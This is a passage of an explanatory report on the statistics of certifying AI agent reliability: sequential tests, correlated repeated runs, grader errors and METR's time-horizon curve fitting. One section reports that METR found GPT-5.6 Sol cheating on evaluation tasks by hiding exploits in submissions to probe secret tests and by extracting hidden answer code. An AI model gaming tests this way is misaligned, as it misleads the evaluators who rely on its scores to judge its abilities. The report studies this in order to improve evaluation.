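*Trials needed to certify 95 percent. The right-hand column uses the bet best suited to an agent at 99 percent.*

With this bet, an agent at 99 percent passes after about 122 trials on average. Within a budget of 153 trials, it passes 84 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent under the fixed test. Khosravi and Huo similarly found that their method lost little power to fixed methods when evaluators checked the results only once, halfway through or later.

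The size of the bet also affects how many trials are needed. The largest possible bet stakes everything on each success. It reproduces the zero-failure test, since an agent passes after 59 straight successes and a single failure loses the whole stake. A bet suited to an agent that succeeds 96 percent of the time is so small that an agent at 99 percent would need about 370 trials on average. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that a badly chosen bet delays certification by a factor of 28, but they measured this on agents exactly at the tested rate, so the figure describes how soon false certificates appeared and is little guide to how long a capable agent would wait. Evaluators who don't know the agent's true rate can divide their stake among several bets. With five equal bets, the best one has to multiply its stake by at most 100 instead of 20, which takes about 39 more successes for the bet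 in the table.

Cruder confidence sequences need many more trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, gives one that divides the 5 percent error probability among all possible looks and computes each bound from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality holds for any success rate, so it doesn't use the fact that results vary little when the rate is near 100 percent. Certifying 95 percent this way would take about 4,200 trials without a failure. A one-sided Hoeffding bound would need 600 even with a single planned look, so most of the 4,200 trials come from combining Hoeffding's inequality with the division of error among looks.

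Other tools stop early when the goal is to estimate a score rather than to pass or fail an agent. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian interval around the score is narrow enough. Pilditch tried it on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 questions asked ten times. It would have removed 57 to 97 percent of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100.

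These savings don't carry over to certifying high success rates. The stopping threshold in the trials was an interval five points wide, which can easily contain both 95 and 99 percent. The software also becomes five times as cautious when a model's success rate falls below 1 percent, because a rare success may reveal a dangerous ability. It has no matching safeguard near 100 percent, where a single failure can decide whether an agent is certified.

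### Testing one version after another

A developer that tests each new model against the same requirement also gives its agents repeated chances to pass by luck. Suppose ten successive versions all have a success rate exactly at the required level, and each takes a separate test on fresh tasks with a 5 percent false-pass rate. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

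That is the worst case. If all ten versions were at 90 percent, the chance that at least one would pass the 59-trial test for 95 percent is only about 2 percent. The problem is most serious when versions stay just below the requirement, as they might for several releases before reaching it. Repeated testing also makes a capable line of models more likely to pass. If three versions in a row are at 99 percent, the chance that at least one passes the 59-trial test is 91 percent, compared with 55 percent for a single version. Whether it is worse to pass a weak agent or fail a capable one depends on what happens after a pass.

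Evaluators who test several versions of an agent can keep the overall false-pass rate at 5 percent by dividing it among the tests. With ten planned tests, each gets 0.5 percent, and the number of trials a version must complete without a failure rises from 59 to 104 for a 95 percent success requirement and from 299 to 528 for 99 percent. If evaluators don't know how many versions they will test, they can give the first test half of the 5 percent, the second half of what remains, and so on. For the 95 percent requirement, the first version would then need 72 trials without a failure, the second 86 and the tenth 194.

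For suites with several test scenarios, *AgentAssay* uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the results by strength and applies the strictest standard only to the strongest. This is less demanding than splitting the allowed error rate equally among the tests, but it requires all the results at once, so it doesn't suit versions that arrive months apart. Any correction requires a complete count of the tests, including those a developer runs privately before announcing a pass.

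### Telling two agents apart

Developers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Comparing two versions takes more runs than testing one agent against a fixed level because both success rates are uncertain. The formula in *AgentAssay* gives about 310 runs of each agent to distinguish a 99 percent success rate from 95 percent, with 90 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The 153-trial test is the corresponding test of one agent against a fixed requirement.

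When an agent fails partway through a task, a workflow can retry the step, verify the current result or replace the agent. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to certify which of these actions succeeds most often. They declare a winner only if its observed success rate exceeds every other action's by more than twice a Hoeffding margin, and otherwise they declare none.

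In simulations where the best action led by 40 points, the rule certified it 40.5 percent of the time with 64 runs per action and 97.9 percent of the time with 128. When the lead was 6 points, the rule certified the best action less than 0.1 percent of the time, even with 512 runs per action. It never certified a wrong winner. In a pilot on 12 real failed tasks with 32 runs per action, no certificate remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

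Xu and colleagues conclude that detecting differences of 5 to 10 points, which are typical in such experiments, would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action. With three actions and a 5 percent error rate, their formula gives about 960 runs of each action for a 10-point lead and 3,800 for a 5-point lead. A sharper test than their Hoeffding bound would need fewer runs, but distinguishing 50 percent from 60 percent with 90 percent power would still take about 420 runs of each action, and distinguishing 50 percent from 55 percent about 1,700.

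Stopping a benchmark partway is a cheaper option, and how well it works varies widely. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, took published results in which many agents had already attempted every task and replayed them in random order. He then asked how much of each benchmark an evaluator would have needed to reach the same verdict on which of two agents scored higher. A partial run counted as enough only if it met all of these conditions:

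- At most 5 percent of verdicts were wrong in either direction.
- At most 5 percent of verdicts came before the run had covered every required group of tasks.
- At most 25 percent of comparisons remained unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 585 | 15% |
| tau-bench (dealing with users) | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | about 500 | 90% |
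| SWE-bench Lite (fixing software) | 300 | more than 95% |

On SWE-bench Verified, running a quarter of the tasks kept wrong verdicts within the limit, but only because 94 percent of comparisons ended without a verdict. A partial test's low error rate therefore means little without the share of comparisons left undecided. On SWE-bench Lite, requiring a larger lead reduced the share of tasks needed, from 55 percent for a 5-point lead to 35 percent for a 10-point lead.

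Huang's percentages measure agreement with a finished benchmark, not success on new tasks, so they can't replace the trial counts for certification. But his result on running the cheapest tasks first applies directly to long tasks, because short tasks are usually the cheapest and evaluators are tempted to start with them. On tau-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks first used only 11.5 percent of the cost, but it always missed some of the required subject areas and gave the wrong verdict in four of the five comparisons where one agent led by more than five points.

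## Repeated runs, similar tasks and scoring errors

The trial counts so far assume that trials are independent and scored correctly. Tests on long tasks seldom meet these conditions, because evaluators run the same few tasks several times, many tasks are similar, and some graders make mistakes.

### Why 40 runs on 5 tasks are not 40 trials

Suppose an agent attempts each of 5 week-long tasks 8 times and succeeds every time. If these were 40 independent trials, the lower confidence bound on its success rate would be 93 percent. But if the agent either always or never succeeds at a given task, the first run on each task determines the results of the other seven. The evidence is then 5 successes in 5 trials, and the lower bound is 55 percent.

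The right figure depends on how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. Let pᵢ be its chance of success on task i, and let p be the average over the population, which is the success rate. The variance of a single trial on a randomly drawn task has two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ between tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within tasks

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task and 1 if every task is either a sure success or a sure failure. It also equals the correlation between two runs on the same task.

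If evaluators run k tasks m times each, the variance of the overall score is the between-task part divided by k plus the within-task part divided by k × m. Extra runs shrink only the within-task part. Comparing this variance with that of independent trials gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent trials is the total number of runs, n, divided by what survey statisticians call the design effect. With 8 runs on each of 5 tasks and a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between runs on the same task, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2. Since 40 / 5.2 is 7.7, the 40 runs carry as much information as about 8 independent trials.

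| Runs on each of 5 tasks | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 16.7 | 8.3 | 5.6 |

*Effective sample size from repeated runs on 5 tasks.*

With unlimited runs, the effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by ρ. At ρ = 0.6, the limit is 8.3 trials for these 5 tasks, and adding a sixth task would raise it to 10.

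### How much METR's runs repeat one another

METR's data show strong agreement between a model's runs on the same task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) counted how often all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way, using 26 AI models and the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. If runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60 percent of the run sets would be unanimous, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The actual share was 83 percent.

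The gap is widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Six independent runs, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would all agree only about 3 percent of the time. As noted earlier, GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon, split evenly between success and failure. If we treat the success rates on those tasks as 1 and 0 and assume a rate of 50 percent on each of the rest, ρ is about 0.67. It is higher if success rates also varied among the remaining tasks, so the ρ of 0.6 in the example above is not pessimistic.

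Runs might also agree because they shared a server or a temporary fault. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested for this by grouping METR's runs into batches by start time and comparing pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. The excess correlation within batches was about −0.04 on Time Horizon 1.1 and 0.01 on the older suite, so there was no sign of a shared fault. However, the test was weak, detecting a true excess of 0.1 in only 5 to 13 percent of simulations.

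Similar tasks reduce the effective sample size, as repeated runs do. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, about 2.9 per family. If, for illustration, outcomes on two tasks from the same family had a correlation of 0.3, one run on each task would be equivalent to roughly 145 independent trials. If the tasks in each family were near-copies, the runs would be equivalent to 79 trials or fewer, because unequal family sizes lower the number further. Zhao accounted for this similarity by resampling whole families when computing intervals.

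### When another run helps and when only another task does

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers Milletarì and Kundu set out a general method for such data in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They group runs within tasks, tasks within scenarios such as retail or health care, and scenarios within a benchmark. At each level, they average the results from the level below and add the variance between units at that level. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new scenarios must therefore count scenarios as well as tasks, and a benchmark with five scenarios is a small sample for this purpose, however many tasks it has.

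Their simulated example has 20 tasks with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 runs on each. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while accounting for which runs share a task gives 7.3 points. The first estimate is 2.93 times too small, so the 400 runs give about as much information as 47 independent trials. With more runs per task, the first estimate keeps shrinking, while the correct one levels off because there are still only 20 tasks.

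Real benchmarks differ in how much information repeated runs add. Milletarì and Kundu also analysed Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows. On its 104 banking tasks, the model succeeded 47.9 percent of the time, with a standard error of 3.0 points. About 280 independent trials would give the same precision, but the analysis used at least 2,080 runs because it required at least 20 per task. This implies a ρ between 0.3 and 0.4, lower than for GPT-5 on METR's mid-length tasks.

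How many runs to buy depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is how an agent performs on these particular tasks, more runs can make the answer as precise as desired. If the question is about the population, uncertainty about unseen tasks remains even when the evaluator knows every pᵢ exactly. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per task that gives the most precise estimate of the population success rate is

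m = √((cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, four runs per task are best if a new task costs 24 times as much as a run, and METR's six runs per task would be best if it cost 54 times as much. New long tasks are expensive, so repeating old ones is often a sensible use of money, even though each repeated run adds little information.

Repeats are less useful for certifying very high success rates. Suppose an agent completes 30 tasks ten times each without a failure. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing on every task, it has a 21 percent chance of completing all 30 tasks when each is run once but almost no chance of completing all 300 runs, so the repeats protect against a false pass. If instead it always fails on 5 percent of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, its chance of a perfect record is 21 percent whether evaluators run each task once or ten times.

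When every run succeeds, evaluators cannot tell which situation they are in, because both parts of the observed variance are zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that an estimated error of zero on a task does not establish a success probability of exactly 1. The safe procedure is to count tasks instead of runs and to pass a task only if every run on it succeeds. The chance of succeeding in every run cannot exceed the chance of succeeding in one, so a lower bound on the first is also a lower bound on the second. If all 30 of 30 tasks pass, the bound is 90.5 percent, however many times the agent ran each task.

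### Success across tasks and repeatability on one task

The probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task is called pass^k, a metric from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. If pᵢ is the agent's probability of success on task i, the success rate is the average of pᵢ over tasks, and pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ.

Two agents can have the same success rate and very different repeatability. One might always succeed on 80 percent of tasks and always fail on the rest, so its pass^8 is 80 percent. Another might have an 80 percent chance of success on every task, which gives a pass^8 of 17 percent. The two look the same in a test of the success rate, but they suit different uses. If a manager can learn which tasks the first agent handles, those are safe to delegate. The second fails unpredictably, so it suits work that a user can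 easily check and run again.

Real agents lie between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded on retail tasks 61 percent of the time in one attempt and 25 percent of the time in all eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 61 percent chance, the rate of success in all eight would have been about 2 percent. Khanal and colleagues also ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks and found that repeated runs systematically violated independence.

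METR's data show the same pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50 percent horizon. If runs were independent and tasks of equal length were equally hard, an agent would need an 84 percent success rate to have a 50 percent chance of four straight successes. METR found that the 80 percent horizon is 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, so the 84 percent horizon should be shorter still. The actual gap is smaller because runs on the same task often have the same outcome.

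With C successes in N runs on a task, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the C successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N. For 4 successes in 6 runs and k = 2, this is 6/15, or 40 percent. Squaring the observed rate gives 44 percent, and this method overestimates pass^k on average. Evaluators have to compute the estimate for each task before averaging, because raising the overall success rate to the power k ignores the differences between tasks.

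An agent's success rate can rise just because it succeeds more consistently. Milletarì and Kundu compared the base Qwen model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. Success on the banking tasks rose from 47.9 to 62.4 percent, but across the whole benchmark the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts barely changed. The training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

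*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) includes repeatability in a broader measure of reliability. The researchers tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2 × observed success rate − 1)². A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. A task with four successes scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs sometimes agree by chance.

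Consistency was low for all models. *New Paper*, an earlier summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30 to 75 percent for 14 models. Those figures may be out of date, because the published version of the paper acknowledges a mistake in the preprint's consistency calculation. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. For most models, the tests used the least random setting available, so results may vary more in ordinary use.

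These results are compatible with the unanimity in METR's data because the two groups compare agreement between runs with different baselines. Nguyen and Fithian found that runs agree more than independent trials would, while Rabanser and colleagues found that they agree less than a dependable system's should. An intraclass correlation ρ between 0 and 1 produces both results. For an agent that succeeds half the time overall, the Princeton score equals ρ, apart from a small upward bias from using five runs.

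Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that consistency may stop mattering once failures are rare enough. They answer that high-stakes autonomous work would need a success rate of 99.9 to 99.999 percent to reach that point. Certifying the higher figure would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

### Broken tasks and wrong verdicts

Scoring errors limit what a test can certify even when the trials are independent. If the grader rejects correct work on 1 percent of tasks, a flawless agent would be scored as succeeding on only 99 percent of them. A test designed to certify a 99 percent success rate would therefore pass that agent at most 5 percent of the time, however many trials it includes. An agent with a true rate of 99.5 percent would have an observed rate of 98.5 percent and would pass the 299-trial test about 1 percent of the time.

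Evaluators who know how often the grader errs can correct for it. Let a be the chance that the grader rejects correct work, b the chance that it accepts incorrect work, and s the agent's true success rate:

observed rate = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

s = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. To certify an agent, evaluators put the lower bound on the observed rate into the second formula. If a is 1 percent and b is zero, a lower bound of 98.01 percent on the observed rate is enough to certify a true rate of 99 percent.

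The correction makes certification possible again, but a flawless agent needs a much larger test to pass reliably. A test of 150 trials without a failure would now be enough to certify an agent, but a flawless one would pass it only 22 percent of the time, because it would usually meet a broken task. Giving that agent a 90 percent chance of passing takes about 1,280 tasks, with up to 17 failures allowed. Without broken tasks, it would pass the 299-trial test every time.

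A grader that accepts wrong answers makes an agent look better than it is. If the grader accepts 30 percent of wrong answers, 299 successes in 299 trials certify a true success rate of only 98.6 percent, and certifying 99 percent takes 427 successes in 427 trials. When evaluators know the error rates only roughly, the cautious choice is the lowest plausible value of a and the highest plausible value of b.

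Repairing the task set is better than correcting the statistics, though it can shrink the sample considerably. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose markedly on the clean subset. But a perfect score on 26 tasks gives a lower bound of 89 percent on the success rate, compared with 94 percent for 50 tasks. Evaluators who recheck verdicts also need to examine successes, because if they review only failures, every mistake they find raises the agent's score.

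Human baselines help catch broken tasks, because a person's success shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct solution. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked valid human timings for 29 percent of its tasks, sometimes because too few people had succeeded. A single scoring error matters most on long tasks, which most often lack this check.

### When a successful run is a cheat

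A grader can also record a false success when a program passes its checks but the agent hasn't done the task. METR (2026) found this problem in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

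The estimated 50 percent time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other estimates, because it accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement about what counts as success. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. It also assumes that the model would have done as well on the discarded runs as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat most when a task is hard.

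METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. These conclusions may well be right, but they rest on expert judgement because the success rates were not robust enough to test them.

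Evaluators can count disputed runs against whichever claim they want to make. They score cheating as failure when certifying a success rate and as success when ruling one out, since an agent that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. Both claims stay sound, but more agents end up neither certified nor ruled out. This rule covers only detected cheating. Undetected cheating is scored as success and belongs in b. METR noted that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so an estimate of b from one suite may not hold for another.

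### From suite tasks to the work they stand for

Even with enough independent tasks and perfect scoring, a test can estimate the success rate only for the population from which its tasks came. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for judging time horizons starts with whether solving the tasks means that an AI is capable in the intended sense, which their own analysis assumes. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

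In one example, an agent completes one kind of task 20 percent of the time and another kind 80 percent of the time. The first kind makes up 75 percent of the task population, so the agent's overall success rate is 35 percent. A suite with equal numbers of each kind would give 50 percent, and more runs would only make evaluators more confident in the wrong figure. Evaluators who know the true proportions can reweight the results, but they cannot do this for kinds of work that the suite leaves out.

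An agent certified on week-long software tasks could do much better or much worse on other week-long work, so matching task length is not enough. Khanal and colleagues gave agents partial credit for tasks in several fields. Between the shortest tasks and those that take people two hours or more, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which the time a task takes people predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding video and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

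Without assumptions about the missing work, evaluators can claim only this much:

overall success rate ≥ share of the work that the suite covers × success rate on that share

If a suite covers 95 percent of a laboratory's research work and an agent has a certified success rate of 99 percent on the suite, its guaranteed success rate on all the work is about 94 percent. A suite that leaves out more than 1 percent of the work cannot certify a 99 percent success rate overall, and neither can an uncorrected test in which more than 1 percent of the tasks are broken.

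Evaluators could improve coverage by drawing tasks at random from a log of work that a laboratory's staff have already finished. Some of those tasks would have no clear criterion of success, and evaluators might be tempted to drop them. If they dropped 30 of every 100 tasks, a certified rate of 99 percent on the rest would guarantee success on only about 69 percent of the work in the log. To claim 99 percent for all of it, they would have to assume that the agent does as well on the dropped tasks.

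## Reading high success rates off a fitted curve

Week-long tasks are the scarcest kind, so counting successes on them alone gives evaluators little data. Fitting a curve lets them use an agent's results at every task length. They assume that the success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer, fit the curve to all the results, and read off the length at which it crosses 80, 95 or 99 percent. This gives them an estimate even at lengths where they have almost no tasks, but the estimate depends on the shape they assumed for the curve.

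### The logistic curve and its slope

METR assumes that an agent's success rate on a task of length t is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, since the predicted success rate on a task of length h is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. The slope, β, sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success (successes per failure) on a task of length t are (h / t)^β, so halving the task's length multiplies the odds by 2^β. With a slope of 1 the odds double, and with a slope of 0.6 they rise by about half.

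Solving the formula for t gives the task length at which the agent has any chosen success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The bracket is 1/4 for 80 percent, 1/19 for 95 percent and 1/99 for 99 percent. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 3 hours |
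| 95% | 5 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |

Agents with these two slopes would appear at the same point on METR's headline chart, but their 95 percent horizons would differ by a factor of seven and their 99 percent horizons by a factor of more than twenty.

Both slopes are realistic. In the original time horizon paper, the 50 percent horizon is four to six times the 80 percent horizon, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Later models have had flatter curves. METR first estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.58, and by the formula the model's 95 percent horizon would be just under 2 minutes and its 99 percent horizon about 7 seconds.

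Small errors in the slope cause larger errors in the estimated horizon as the required success rate rises. If the true slope is 0.66 and evaluators estimate 0.6, they understate the 80 percent horizon by about a fifth, the 95 percent horizon by more than a third and the 99 percent horizon by half, even if their 50 percent horizon is exactly right.

### How METR estimates the curve

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, set out the procedure in a March 2026 note for METR. Each agent attempts each task several times. For any candidate values of h and β, the formula predicts a success rate p for every task, and the fit compares those predictions with the share of attempts that succeeded, S:

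score = sum over tasks of w × [S × ln(p) + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)]

For each agent, METR chooses the h and β that maximize this score. The score is a weighted log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed results would be if the curve were right. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones. Because S is a share, running a task eight times instead of once gives it no extra weight.

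For confidence intervals, METR uses a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the whole evaluation by drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights and fit a new curve.

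After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval. Drawing families first makes the interval reflect the number of distinct kinds of task rather than the number of runs.

The bootstrap only resamples existing results, so it never produces a task longer than the longest in the suite or a kind of failure that no agent run has shown. If an agent succeeded on every run, every new sample would be perfect too, and the score would keep rising as h increased, so there would be no finite estimate. The exact bounds from counts would still work.

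### Why short tasks move the long end

Adjusting a two-parameter curve to fit one range of task lengths also changes its predictions at other lengths. Fitting by likelihood makes this worse because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A failure on a task where the curve predicted 99.9 percent success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, as much as ten failures on tasks where it predicted even odds. Agents do sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, so the fit produces a flatter curve, which predicts occasional failures on short tasks but also more successes on very long ones.

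Barry demonstrated the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. If we take the new horizons as 9 and 2 hours, the slope rose from about 0.6 to 0.9. The 95 percent horizon would then go from 5 minutes to about 22, and the 99 percent horizon from about 20 seconds to nearly 4 minutes. A few odd failures on easy tasks can therefore change the horizons at high success rates several times over.

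The suite also constrains the curve poorly at long task lengths. It has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR's curve for Opus 4.6 still predicts 37 percent success at that length. Barry found that the change to short tasks substantially lowered the 50 percent horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because that model's horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

Improvement on long tasks can also lower the horizon at high success rates. Kwa, in a January 2026 note for METR, warned that the 20, 50 and 80 percent horizons are not separate measurements, since all three come from the same two-parameter curve. If a new model does better on the tasks it rarely solves, the curve flattens and its 80 percent horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse on any task. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 had a record 50 percent horizon but about the same 80 percent horizon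 as older models.

### How wide the intervals are

Kwa says that METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. For the strongest models of 2026 they were wider:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 13 |
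| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 8 |

Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR on the Opus 4.6 estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." That estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact, since the new interval easily contains the old estimate. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but Kwa sees little point in caring whether one model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of another.

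Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise. METR re-estimated 14 models when it moved to the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January 2026. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, and the intervals for recent models became significantly tighter, which METR attributes to doubling the number of long tasks.

The November 2026 update includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America, and these should improve the fit at its upper end. Time horizons remain hard to interpret at this level. Kinniment and colleagues put their diagnostics in a separate appendix.

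All the intervals in the table are for 50 percent success. An interval for the 95 or 99 percent horizon would have to add the uncertainty in the slope, which the formula magnifies. It would also have to account for possible error in the shape of the logistic curve, which METR's bootstrap does not do.

### Other curves through the same results

METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, so anyone can try a different curve. Barry compared the logistic curve with about ten alternatives. Some kept the logistic shape but gave all agents the same slope, or multiplied every prediction by 0.995 to cap predicted success at 99.5 percent. He based that cap loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. Others used a Weibull curve, borrowed from the study of survival times, or a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent very slowly. The rest made few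 assumptions about shape and followed the local average success rate.

For Opus 4.6, horizon estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent success and 2 at 80 percent. The alternatives mostly lowered the 50 percent horizon, by up to 35 percent for recent models, and raised the 80 percent horizon, by up to 100 percent. Barry notes that these results generally fall within METR's wide confidence intervals.

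Above 80 percent, the choice of curve matters far more. Suppose several of Barry's curves agree exactly at 50 and 80 percent, with horizons of 12 hours and 71 minutes. The logistic curve then puts the 95 percent horizon at 5.3 minutes, the Weibull curve at 3.6 minutes and the Cauchy curve at 1 second. At 99 percent, the logistic curve gives 20 seconds, the Weibull curve 8 seconds, and the logistic curve with a 99.5 percent ceiling 7 seconds. The Cauchy curve gives a length too short for any task. Even when results determine the 50 and 80 percent horizons, the 99 percent horizon depends almost entirely on which curve the analyst chooses.

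*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted a METR-style logistic curve and an exponential curve, which corresponds to a constant hazard, to results on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave 50 percent horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of the data and warns against reading it as a description of how a model's reasoning breaks down. The choice of curve matters at high success rates. An exponential curve with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has a 95 percent horizon of 53 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of 10 minutes, about ten and thirty times as long as the corresponding horizons on the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

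Barry compared the curves by cross-validation. He removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope predicted best by both of his measures. Most other logistic versions, the Weibull curve and one of the flexible curves did about equally well. Estimating a separate slope for each agent evidently added more noise than information.

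If all agents share a slope, the 95 percent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for every agent, so it can't measure reliability separately from ability. A trigger set at a 95 percent horizon of one hour would then be equivalent to a trigger set at some fixed 50 percent horizon, and would not show whether a particular agent was unusually dependable.

Horizons that compare agents with people depend on the slope even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a logistic curve to the human baseliners as well, since people also fail more often on longer tasks, and finds where the human and agent curves cross. The length at which they cross doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon over the same period doubled every 6.8 months. With h and β for the agent and h₀ and β₀ for people, the crossing point is at

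ln(t) = (β × ln(h) − β₀ × ln(h₀)) / (β − β₀)

The denominator is the difference between two estimated slopes. When the slopes are close, a small error in either can move the crossing point by a large factor, so the rapid growth may result as much from dividing by a small difference as from the models.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a related post, measured how the model does when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the post acknowledges that the S-shaped fit becomes less appropriate as more benchmarks saturate.

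### Tasks that are equally hard at different lengths

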